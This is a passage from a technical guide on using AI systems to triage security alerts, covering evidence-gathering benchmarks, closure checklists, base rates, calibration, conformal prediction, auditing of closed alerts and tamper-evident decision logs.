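Stronger models are clearly better at judging evidence they already have. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave 11 models the relevant files for 135 alerts and 25 incidents, and found that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did significantly better than earlier models. In the insider-threat test *OrgForge-IT* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 identified both guilty employees and nobody else. The other eight models also accused an employee whom a phone scammer had deceived. This test is very small, with only two guilty employees, and its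 data is synthetic.

Gathering the evidence is still harder than judging it. Lin and colleagues included cases in which the right decision was to do nothing, but the model had to investigate before it could know that. Claude Opus 5 stopped too early in 35% to 37% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30% to 35%, depending on the software that ran the model. When three of the ten configurations judged a proposed action from a fixed description, they were at least 95% accurate, but when they had to investigate the same cases themselves, they succeeded in at most 52%. The tasks were outside security, and newer models exist, but a SOC should be wary of any accuracy figure from a test that gives the model the evidence.

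A related test, *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), let agents look up safety-relevant facts that a tool had omitted. Having this option reduced unsafe actions for all ten models, though they differed in whether they looked up the missing facts.

Even well-organised evidence can be hard to interpret. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could tell how far an attack had progressed, and allowed them to answer that the evidence was insufficient. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common answers, and some correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. In one example, a web server's log shows a request to print the password file and a success code, but only the machine's audit log and the network reply show that the command ran and returned data.

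CORTEX, the system Wei and colleagues built, divides triage by type of activity instead of by argument. One agent routes the alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as unusual logins or changed credentials. A separate agent for each workflow gathers evidence according to set criteria, and a final agent writes the report. CORTEX escalates the alert if the findings from any workflow warrant it. This rule protects against a mistaken dismissal in one workflow, but not against the first agent failing to send the alert to the right workflow.

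On alerts from production SOCs, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 for identifying alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent. The paper reports that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but it defines the rate using alerts that the system wrongly called non-actionable. Such alerts are normally counted as false negatives, so it is unclear which kind of error fell.

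CORTEX also classifies alerts with insufficient evidence as "non-actionable", the same category it uses for alerts with a known harmless cause. Under AIDA's standard, this is the wrong default because it treats unexplained alerts as if they had been explained.

Neither design supplies the local knowledge that often settles a case, such as the students' use of tunnels. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, describes an in-house system that looks up how analysts closed alerts from the same rule over the past 30 days. The system gives the agent their reasons, including any correction of an earlier AI verdict. This should help with recurring harmless alerts. But one wrong dismissal could also lead the agent to dismiss later alerts wrongly, so it should still check that the earlier cause applies to the new alert.

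### A checklist for closing an alert

In the workstation example, the AI system recommended closing the alert because the rare domain looked like a software update service. The table lists what a SOC could require before accepting that recommendation.

| Requirement | In the workstation case |
|---|---|
| A specific harmless cause | A named program, signed by its publisher, contacted that publisher's update server |
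| Evidence that an attacker could not easily fake | The software inventory lists the program on this machine, and the publisher's documentation lists the domain |
| Searches that could have found an attack | The workstation's sensor was sending logs that hour, and the same search finds a connection already known to be there |
| A cause that covers all the activity | The update program made every connection to the domain, and nothing else suspicious happened in that hour |
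| A challenge from a separate context | A reviewer who sees only the claim and the records finds no contradiction or important gap |
| No open question that could change the verdict | Otherwise, the alert goes to an analyst |

The original recommendation fails at the start because "looks like an update service" does not name a program, and an attacker can register a domain with "update" in its name. Under the odds rule, a name is not evidence either way if an attacker would choose it as readily as a software company would.

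Suppose the agent tries again and finds the signed update program in the inventory. That explains every connection to the domain except the one in record 4432, which an unsigned program made, so the alert should go to an analyst. If the analyst confirms that the unsigned program is an installer the IT department deployed that morning, they can close the alert with that reason attached.

This is more than many SOCs ask of their staff, since the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study gave both the right verdict and the right reason less than a third of the time. The policy layer can easily enforce some of it by rejecting a dismissal that cites no records, or one that relies on a search of a machine whose sensor wasn't reporting. It can't decide whether an inventory entry explains a connection, so a capable model or a person still has to judge that.

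When an alert recurs daily, an engineer can confirm its cause once and write a narrow exception for it. If the company's scanner triggers the same rule every night, the exception would cover only that address, that rule and those hours, and would have an expiry date. An attacker who took over the scanner could use the exception to avoid detection, so it should cover only activity that scanning requires.

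## Measuring error rates and setting thresholds

A checklist can stop a poorly supported closure, but it doesn't show how often the closures that pass it are wrong. A SOC has to measure that, and because attacks are rare, the most obvious measurements are misleading.

### Base rates

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small site whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records are malicious. Suppose a detector flags 99% of the malicious records and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,020 alerts a day, of which about 20 are real, so its precision (the share of alerts that are real) is about 2%.

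For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the formula is:

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When the base rate of malicious records is tiny, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. If Axelsson's site cuts its false-alarm rate to 0.001%, a detector that catches every malicious record has a precision of about two-thirds, and one that catches only 70% of them still reaches 58%.

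Test sets hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of them than of real data. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) evaluates programs that screen agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent. The best detector missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. About 60% of the test skills were malicious, so roughly 96% of its warnings would be correct. But an earlier survey cited in the paper confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. With the same error rates, the detector would raise about 6,300 warnings on those public skills, and only about 2% would be correct.

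If 0.01% of alerts are attacks, a program that closes every alert is right 99.99% of the time. A SOC therefore needs to know what share of attacks the system closes (100% for this program), as well as what share of closed alerts are attacks (0.01%).

### Calibration

Precision describes a whole group of alerts, but a decision about one alert needs a probability for that alert, which a score provides only if it is calibrated. To check this, an evaluator sorts alerts with known answers into bins by score, often ten, and compares each bin's average score with its share of attacks. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each bin:

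ECE = Σ (n(k) / N) × |share of attacks in bin k − average score in bin k|

Suppose 800 alerts have an average score of 0.02 and 1% are attacks, while another 200 have an average score of 0.60 and 30% are attacks. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068. The high-scoring group contributes 0.06 of this because its scores are, on average, twice its attack rate.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), it also measures how well a model separates attacks from harmless alerts.

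ECE and the Brier score can both be close to zero, their best value, for a useless model. If 0.01% of alerts are attacks and a model gives every alert a score of zero, both measures equal 0.0001. A SOC should therefore check calibration among alerts near its decision threshold. It needs many such alerts because the number of attacks among them varies by chance. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 alerts a score of 1%, 10 would be attacks on average, but anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising.

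An engineer can often repair a badly calibrated score by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. The curve is valid only at the base rate of the data used to fit it. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set in which half the alerts are attacks, so the odds that an alert with that score is an attack are 9 to 1. If only one alert in 10,000 is an attack in the live system, and attacks and harmless alerts otherwise look the same as in the test, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

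### From a probability to a decision

Let C_false be the cost of acting on a harmless alert and C_miss the cost of failing to act on an attack. If the probability of an attack is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack costs $50,000, the threshold is about 1% when a false action costs $500 and about 9% when it costs $5,000. The same alert could therefore justify isolating a laptop but not a server, which is consistent with the earlier sorting of actions by reversibility and reach.

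At a threshold of 1%, about 99 in 100 alerts just above it are harmless. That threshold can still be right, but analysts may stop responding to the alerts. Axelsson, drawing on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, expects most operators to lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. C_false should include this lost attention as well as the minutes an analyst spends on the alert.

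The formula also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If isolating a machine would save only half of the $50,000, then C_miss is $25,000 and the $500 action is justified only when the probability is at least about 2%.

Costs and probabilities must refer to the same unit. At Axelsson's site, taking a $500 action on every flagged record would cost about $500,000 a day for benign records and prevent at most $100,000 of damage, because the 20 malicious records belong to only two intrusions. The action seems worthwhile if the 2% of flagged records that are malicious is compared with the 1% threshold, but that comparison counts the damage from each intrusion once per record.

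Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used a 2015 benchmark of network traffic to simulate the effect of setting a threshold based on how harmful each type of error is. They treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. With raw scores and the usual threshold of 0.5, one classifier missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. With calibrated scores and the lower threshold, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms.

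The simulation changed the scores and the threshold together, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. A further safety rule, which escalated any score between 0.45 and 0.55 as uncertain, had no effect because those scores already exceeded the 0.0909 threshold. The benchmark also contains tens of thousands of attacks. In a SOC where attacks are rare, lowering the threshold would catch far fewer attacks for each extra false alarm.

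### What a language model's confidence is worth

The easiest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write code for 100 security-sensitive tasks and state how likely the code was to be secure. Between 5% and 17% of the code both worked and was secure. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.25 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Changing the temperature made little difference.

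Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted code that failed its functional tests as insecure, even though the prompt told the models to assume that the code had passed them. Confidence calculated from token probabilities was even worse calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.8 for the two models whose token probabilities were available.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), an older study of a different task, found smaller calibration errors. It used GPT-4o's token probabilities to estimate the model's confidence in facts it extracted from threat reports. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.13 and 0.28, depending on the kind of fact. Fine-tuning the model on such reports made calibration worse for three of the four kinds, and for attack campaigns the ECE rose from 0.25 to 0.48. A SOC that adapts a model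 to its own data therefore has to measure calibration again.

Fitting a curve can correct a confidence score that is consistently too high, but not one that ranks answers at random. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a 2026 audit outside security, tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

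None of these models is among the strongest available now, and newer ones may be better calibrated. A SOC can check this by treating the stated confidence as a raw score and comparing it with outcomes on its own alerts.

### Repeated runs

Running a system several times on the same cases shows how much its verdicts depend on chance. Jajodia and colleagues found that outputs in incident analysis varied even at a temperature of zero and with a fixed random seed.

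A detector's F1 score can stay nearly the same across runs while its individual verdicts change, because different mistakes can produce similar scores. When Yang and colleagues ran four detectors three times each, F1 usually varied by less than 0.02. But one detector changed its verdict on 42.2% of the skills in a test set where its F1 varied by only 0.016. The highest rate of changed verdicts was 64.3%, for another detector and test set. A report that gives only the average F1 would hide this inconsistency.

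How much results vary between identical runs depends on the task. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) tested each question about logs five times. Most answers scored the same every time, but a few alternated between completely right and completely wrong. In *The History Is the Detector*, ten identical vulnerability scans of one code library produced 243 distinct findings. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one, so a single scan would have given an incomplete list.

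Findings that recur are more likely to be real, but recurrence doesn't prove them. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on small web applications. Of the 158 model findings that matched Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 other findings appeared only once. Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference, so these figures measure agreement with its product.

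In all 25 runs on one application, the models wrongly reported that an attacker could inject database commands. The function they flagged only wrote the command to a log and never executed it. All 25 runs on another application reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed. This one was probably real, so agreement across runs did not distinguish it from the false finding.

Voting also fails to correct errors that a model makes consistently. In 2026, *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* had Claude Haiku 4.5 resolve 50 conflicts between database records ten times each. The model gave the same answer to each conflict every time, including two that were wrong. In ALERT-BENCH, a majority vote over three investigations still missed more than half of the attacks. A SOC should report both the error rate and the share of cases whose verdict changes between runs, and send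 those cases to an analyst.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single verdict with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. The split version sets aside some data for this purpose:

1. Collect n alerts with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, calculate how badly the true label fits, for example 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
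3. Choose an error rate α, sort these misfit values from smallest to largest, and let q be the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new alert, keep every label whose misfit value is at most q.

With 999 alerts and α = 0.05, q is the 950th value. Suppose it is 0.80. If the model gives a new alert a 5% probability of being an attack, "attack" has a misfit of 0.95 and "benign" has 0.05, so only "benign" stays in the set. At a 30% probability of attack, the misfit values are 0.70 and 0.30, so both labels stay and the alert goes to an analyst.

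The guarantee is that the set C(x) contains the true label y with probability at least 1 − α:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

It relies on exchangeability, meaning that the old alerts and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new alert's misfit value is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it exceeds q at most 5% of the time.

This guarantee is too weak for triage. If 0.01% of alerts are attacks, a system could answer "benign" every time, miss every attack and still exceed 95% coverage. The SOC should calculate a separate q for "attack" from confirmed attacks alone, and close an alert only when "attack" is outside the set. The guarantee then applies to attacks, but calibration requires at least 1/α − 1 confirmed attacks, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only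 19 attacks, there is about a 5% chance that the true coverage is below 85%.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that attackers can change features such as packet counts and connection times to evade detection, which breaks exchangeability. The paper proposes calibrating on traffic altered in the same way, which restores the guarantee if the defender knows the attacker's method and can simulate it. Otherwise, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of misfit values, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A distance of 0.10 would reduce a 95% guarantee to 85%, but a SOC can't measure the distance for an attack it hasn't seen.

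### Detecting drift

Systems also change as staff install software and malware authors release new versions. Conformal methods can detect some of this drift. They calculate a p-value for each new file, which is roughly the share of calibration files that fit their labels at least as badly as the new file fits its own. If nothing has changed, about 5% of new files should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 30% do, the new files probably differ from the calibration files. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes this use of conformal prediction to detect departures from exchangeability.

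Transcend, a method for malware classifiers, applies the idea to each prediction. If the classifier labels a file harmless, Transcend compares the file with known harmless files and rejects the prediction if the p-value is below the threshold for that class. An analyst can then label the file. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues developed a faster version in *Transcending Transcend*, and the intrusion-response framework *FIRCE* (2026) draws on that work. Another method, ADAPT, retrains a malware classifier using its own predictions as labels. This saves analysts' time, but the classifier can end up training on wrong predictions that it made with high confidence.

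A rejection shows that a file is unusual, and new harmless software is unusual too. Malware that closely imitates harmless files may get an ordinary p-value. These methods also can't detect a change in what the SOC wants if the alerts look the same.

The right way to handle an alert often changes. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of alerts about an attacker's address, which analysts escalate until the firewall blocks the address and can dismiss afterwards. REFINE has a language model revise its written triage instructions until it catches every threat in a set of recent alerts. The researchers did this with 100 alerts of each of four types in a real SOC, then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type.

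The system still caught every threat in three of the types. For suspicious processes, it caught an average of 80.7% of 60 threats, so it missed about 12. For credential theft, it missed none, but its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 53.7% because it escalated too many harmless alerts. Most of those alerts came from programs absent from the earlier data. The labels were analysts' decisions, so an attack they had wrongly dismissed would count as harmless.

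Chen and colleagues propose revising the instructions when accuracy drops significantly, or when a check of automatically closed alerts finds a single missed threat. They don't say how many closed alerts to check.

### Auditing closed alerts

The number of closed alerts to sample depends on how low a miss rate the review needs to show. If a share r of closed alerts are attacks, the chance of finding none in n random samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n. If reviewers find no attacks in 300 samples, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 closed alerts are attacks. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are attacks takes about 3,000 samples, again with none found.

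An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Define the group, such as every alert of one type that one version of the system closed in October, and fix n in advance.
2. Have software choose the sample at random, so that nobody can skip the tedious cases.
3. Hide the system's verdict and reasons from the reviewer, and mix in some escalated alerts so that the reviewer doesn't expect every case to be harmless.
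4. Let the reviewer search all the logs, including later events, and answer "attack", "harmless" or "can't tell".
5. Calculate the upper limit from the closed alerts alone, then recalculate it with every "can't tell" as an attack. With one miss the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.
6. After any miss, look for other closures with the same cause and stop closing such alerts automatically until an engineer has fixed the problem.

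A team that finds a miss can't discard the sample and keep drawing new ones until it finds no misses. Reviewers also overlook attacks. If they recognise only 80% of the attacks they see, the limit for a sample with no misses found rises to 3/(0.8n), and the 1-in-1,000 claim requires a sample of about 3,750.

Reviewing 3,000 closures at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours. A SOC can sample more heavily from riskier closures, such as those with scores near the threshold, but it must then calculate a limit for each group and weight the groups by size.

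### Planted attacks

Even if an audit of 3,000 closed alerts finds no attacks, it can't show what share of attacks the system misses. A program that closes every alert misses every attack. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is an attack, it would still pass the audit about 74% of the time, because that is the chance that 3,000 random closures contain no attack.

To estimate the share of attacks the system misses, the SOC needs known attacks, which staff can simulate or replay from recordings. They then count how many the system closes. The 3/n rule applies here too, where n is the number of planted attacks. If the system catches all of 60 planted attacks, it probably misses fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300. In REFINE's test, the perfect result on one alert type was based on only five threats,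 so the true miss rate there could be as high as 45% by the exact formula.

A result measured with planted attacks applies to real attacks only so far as the planted ones resemble them. The 2026 study *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* ran four language models 100 times each against the same machines. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, so replaying one recorded attack many times would test very little of what even one weak attacker might do.

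Large numbers of planted alerts can hide the same problem. Nearly all of the 225 attack alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used came from two detection rules, so they provided much less evidence than 225 different attacks would have. A SOC should count distinct techniques and report results for each. It should also vary the machines, accounts and times involved, because the system may otherwise learn to recognise the test machine.

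Placing an alert directly in the queue tests only triage, while running the attack on a real machine also tests whether the sensors record it and a rule fires. Neither test covers techniques that the staff don't know about, so the SOC should add cases from real incidents, including those that outsiders discovered.

### When a new version voids the results

Every measurement in this section applies to the whole combination of the model, its prompt, its tools, the logs it can search and the threshold. When the model version changes, the SOC cannot rely on the old error rates, calibration curve or conformal limit until it has tested the new combination.

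The same detector can perform very differently depending on the model it runs on. On one set of skills, Yang and colleagues recorded an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor. In Tal and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort had an F1 of 68.8% against the reference, while Opus 4.6 at medium effort had 75.4%.

Changing a prompt can also change a detector's verdicts and error rates. In the 2026 study *Agent Skills in the Wild*, rerunning the same prompt changed 11 of 200 verdicts, and rewording it changed 18. Because some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't, a comparison of prompts needs a control that reruns the original. When Yang and colleagues revised a detector's prompt, its average false positives on one test set fell from 66.3 to 8.7 out of 150 with GPT-5.4. On another test set, the same revision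 made the detector slightly worse with Qwen3.6.

The SOC can keep its labelled alerts and planted attacks, and run the old and new versions on them several times. It should then have the new version classify live alerts without acting on them, while the old one continues to handle them. The most important alerts to check are those that the old version escalated and the new one would close, because only these can include attacks that the old version caught and the new one would miss. Analysts have already investigated these alerts, so the SOC can check many of them without extra work. If there are no such alerts, the new version would have added no missed attacks in that period.

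## Logging decisions so that they can be audited

Someone who discovers an intrusion needs to know who or what dismissed the relevant alert, on what evidence and with what authority. An error rate doesn't provide this because it summarises thousands of alerts. The SOC may have replaced the model by the time the intrusion is discovered, so it has to record these details when the alert is dismissed.

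### What a decision record holds

Suppose the analyst in the workstation example approved the AI system's first draft, which left out log record 4432, and closed the alert. Six weeks later, the domain appears on a published list of attackers' servers. An outsider could reconstruct the decision from a record like this:

| Part of the record | In the workstation case |
|---|---|
| Input | The whole alert as the model received it: workstation-17, the domain and the signature, 12 October 2026, 14:07 |
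| Versions | The exact model version, the full prompt, the tool definitions and the policy rules in force |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, an output limit of 2,000 tokens, and the provider's request number |
| Tool calls | 15:02, log search for workstation-17 and the domain, 14:00 to 15:00 |
| Raw responses | Log records 4411, 4415, 4420 and 4432, complete |
| Model's output | "Benign", citing 4411, 4415 and 4420. Rationale: the domain belongs to a software update service |
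| Policy decision | Approval required, under the rule for this signature |
| Approval | The analyst's name, 15:20, and a copy of the screen, which displayed the three cited records |
| Final action | Ticket closed, 15:20 |
| Later correction | 23 November: domain found on a published list, ticket reopened, with the reviewer's name and reason |

The versions have to be exact because a label such as "latest" can point to a different model next month. The copy of the screen matters because the analyst could have noticed record 4432 only if the interface showed it or linked to it. The correction is a new entry, and the October entries stay unchanged, so a later reader can see what the SOC believed at each date.

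The rationale and the raw responses need different labels. The model wrote the rationale, which is the sentence about an update service. The SIEM returned the four log records, and software outside the model saved them. A reviewer can use those records to judge whether the verdict was right. The rationale is worth keeping because the analyst read it before approving, but logging it proves only that the model wrote it, not that it is faithful.

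Some logging advice blurs this difference. AWS guidance for agents recommends four standard fields for every operation: a trace number, the operation type, the "decision rationale" and the outcome. With only those fields, the reviewer would find a closed ticket and a sentence about an update service, but would not learn about record 4432. AWS's own agent platform also captures tool calls, so its customers can keep more than this minimum.

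### Why running the model again is no substitute

Running a model again with the same input and settings can produce a different answer, so a log that keeps only those is not enough to audit a decision. The answer can change by chance when the temperature is above zero, and even at zero it can change because of the way computers round numbers.

A computer stores a fractional number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example:

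(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding wipes out the 0.1 because it is tiny compared with 10²⁰. Inside a language model, the differences are usually in the last few digits.

A hosted service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can get slightly different token scores a minute later. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

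Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that nearly all hosted models give varying outputs primarily because the load, and therefore the batch size, changes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Services that run on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips have the same problem.

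The lab ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. To fix this, the lab rewrote the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

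The fix makes the model slower. In the lab's speed test, a set of completions took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), by Morph, a company that sells automated code editing, puts the overhead at about 34%. A SOC that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can accept the slowdown and use the fix, since the lab released its code.

Customers of hosted services mostly don't have this choice. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, but promised only its best effort to make outputs repeatable. Chugh, in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, writes that a production service will often return two different completions to the same prompt, even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. A SOC that needs exact repeatability from a provider should require it in the contract and test for it.

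Rerunning the agent in November would not reproduce its October decision, even with a perfectly repeatable model, because its tools would return different results. The SIEM may have deleted the log records by then, and a reputation service that had no record of the domain in October now lists it as hostile. Only the stored tool responses show what information the agent had when it made the decision.

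Once those responses are saved, an engineer can feed the recorded input and tool results to the old model 20 times and count how often it classifies the alert as benign. If it does so every time, the error is probably systematic, and other alerts like this one need checking. If the count is 11 out of 20, chance played a large part. When the model tries to run a search that isn't in the record, that replay has to stop.

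### Detecting changes to the log

A record is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. In a hash chain, each record carries a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the record's contents and the previous record's hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

Here m(i) is the content of record i and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. To show how the chain works, we can use a toy function that turns each record's content into a number, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

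| Record | Content as a number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert received | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Search results, including 4432 | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3. Ticket closed | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

Suppose someone removes log record 4432 from the search results, which changes record 2's content number from 45 to 46. The hash of record 2 should now be 30 (from 7 × 12 + 46 = 130), but the file still has 29, so the check fails. If they also change the 29 to 30, the check on record 3 fails, because its hash should now be 40 and the file has 33.

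An editor who can rewrite the whole file can change that one too, or delete a record. Without record 2, the hash of the closure becomes 14 (7 × 12 + 30 = 114), leaving two records with hashes 12 and 14. This shortened log passes every check and contains no trace of the search. A valid chain therefore proves that the records fit together, but some may be missing.

Digital signatures make it harder to edit a log and rebuild its hash chain, because the editor also needs the signing key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard, combines a SHA-256 chain with optional signatures. The signatures protect the log from an intruder who doesn't have the key, but not from the vendor or SOC that does.

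### Outside witnesses and Merkle trees

A better protection is to regularly give the latest hash to an outside witness, such as an auditor or a customer, who keeps it where the SOC's staff can't alter it. If the witness received 33 on the afternoon of 12 October, a rebuilt chain that ends in 14 can't be the original. The witness needs only the hash, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256, and learns nothing useful about the alerts from it.

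Someone can still change a record before its hash reaches the witness, which is a reason to send hashes every few minutes instead of every night. A search that nobody logged also has no hash, so to find missing records, the SOC has to compare the log with records kept by other systems. If the ticketing system lists 10,000 tickets that the AI system closed in October and the log holds 9,996 decision records, four are missing. The SIEM's list of queries can reveal a search that the decision record omits.

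Checking a chain also takes a lot of data. To link one record to a hash that the witness received a million records later, the auditor has to recompute every hash in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For four records a, b, c and d:

root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

To prove that c belongs to the tree, the SOC hands over c, the hash H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The auditor hashes c, combines the result with the other two hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root that the witness holds. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough for a million records, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other 999,999.

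Public logs of the certificates that identify websites have used Merkle trees for more than a decade. Witnesses to these logs can also request a short proof that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. But like a chain, a Merkle tree can prove only that a record is present.

### Proving which model ran

When a hosted service reports which model version produced an answer, the customer normally has to trust it. The provider could run a cheaper model on busy days without telling anyone. To make the report verifiable, the provider can publish a fixed cryptographic commitment to the model's weights and attach to each output a proof that those weights, applied to that input, give that result. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

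These proofs are slow to generate. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, although the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that speed, one proof for each of 10,000 daily alerts would take up to 2,500 hours of computing a day, and a triage agent calls its model several times per alert. The method also converts the model's arithmetic to whole numbers, so the proof applies to the converted model. Provers have improved since 2024, but the leading models are far larger than the one tested.

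Attested hardware adds much less overhead. The processor runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of which code it loaded, which can include a hash of the weights. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries. The customer has to trust the chip maker and, to some extent, whoever owns the machine. In 2025 an attack called *TEE.fail* extracted signing keys from servers of this type by tapping the wiring to their memory.

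A SOC could run every alert on attested hardware, if its provider offers it. The attestation would show whether the vendor had swapped the model, which is useful when the error rates were all measured on one version. A model whose identity has been verified can still mistake an attacker's domain for an update service.

### What existing standards and tools capture

No single standard or tool seems to cover the whole record in the workstation table. The existing ones were designed for different problems, such as monitoring software, complying with a law or controlling agents.

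OpenTelemetry is an open project that gives software a common format for reporting what it does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines how to record a model call, with standard names for the operation and the model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents. Both are useful when a SOC buys tools from several vendors.

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not published an official release by 21 August. Greptime (2026) notes that the software for recording calls to OpenAI's models saves the text of prompts and answers only if someone switches content capture on. A SOC that kept the default setting could find after a year that its logs contain the time of each call and the model that answered,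 but not the alert itself.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, which ISO says provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for use with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it reached its final draft in spring 2026, while EN 18229-1, the European standard meant to support the AI Act's logging duties, was still out for comment. According to VDE, a German standards body, EN 18229-1 bases the choice of events to log on risk management and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help. A vendor could therefore follow both standards and still have to decide whether to keep raw search results.

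US memorandum M-26-14 covers security logging by federal agencies in general. The Office of Management and Budget issued it on 22 May 2026 to replace a 2021 memorandum (GuidePoint Security, *OMB M-26-14*). Each agency must submit a logging plan with one part for continuous monitoring and another for threat hunting, investigation and forensics (Federal News Network, 2026). Because the memorandum bases logging on risk, an agency has grounds to log its AI system's decisions, but it must decide for itself which fields to record.

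AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, is more specific about what logs should contain. Its control E015, which myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces, requires logs that support investigation, auditing and explanation, and suggests recording inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata. Another control covers the logs' integrity, according to AERF (2026), a draft format for such evidence. The typical evidence for E015 is a screenshot of the logging code or its settings. This shows what the system was set to record on the day of the screenshot, but an assessor would have to check actual records to find out whether the system recorded it.

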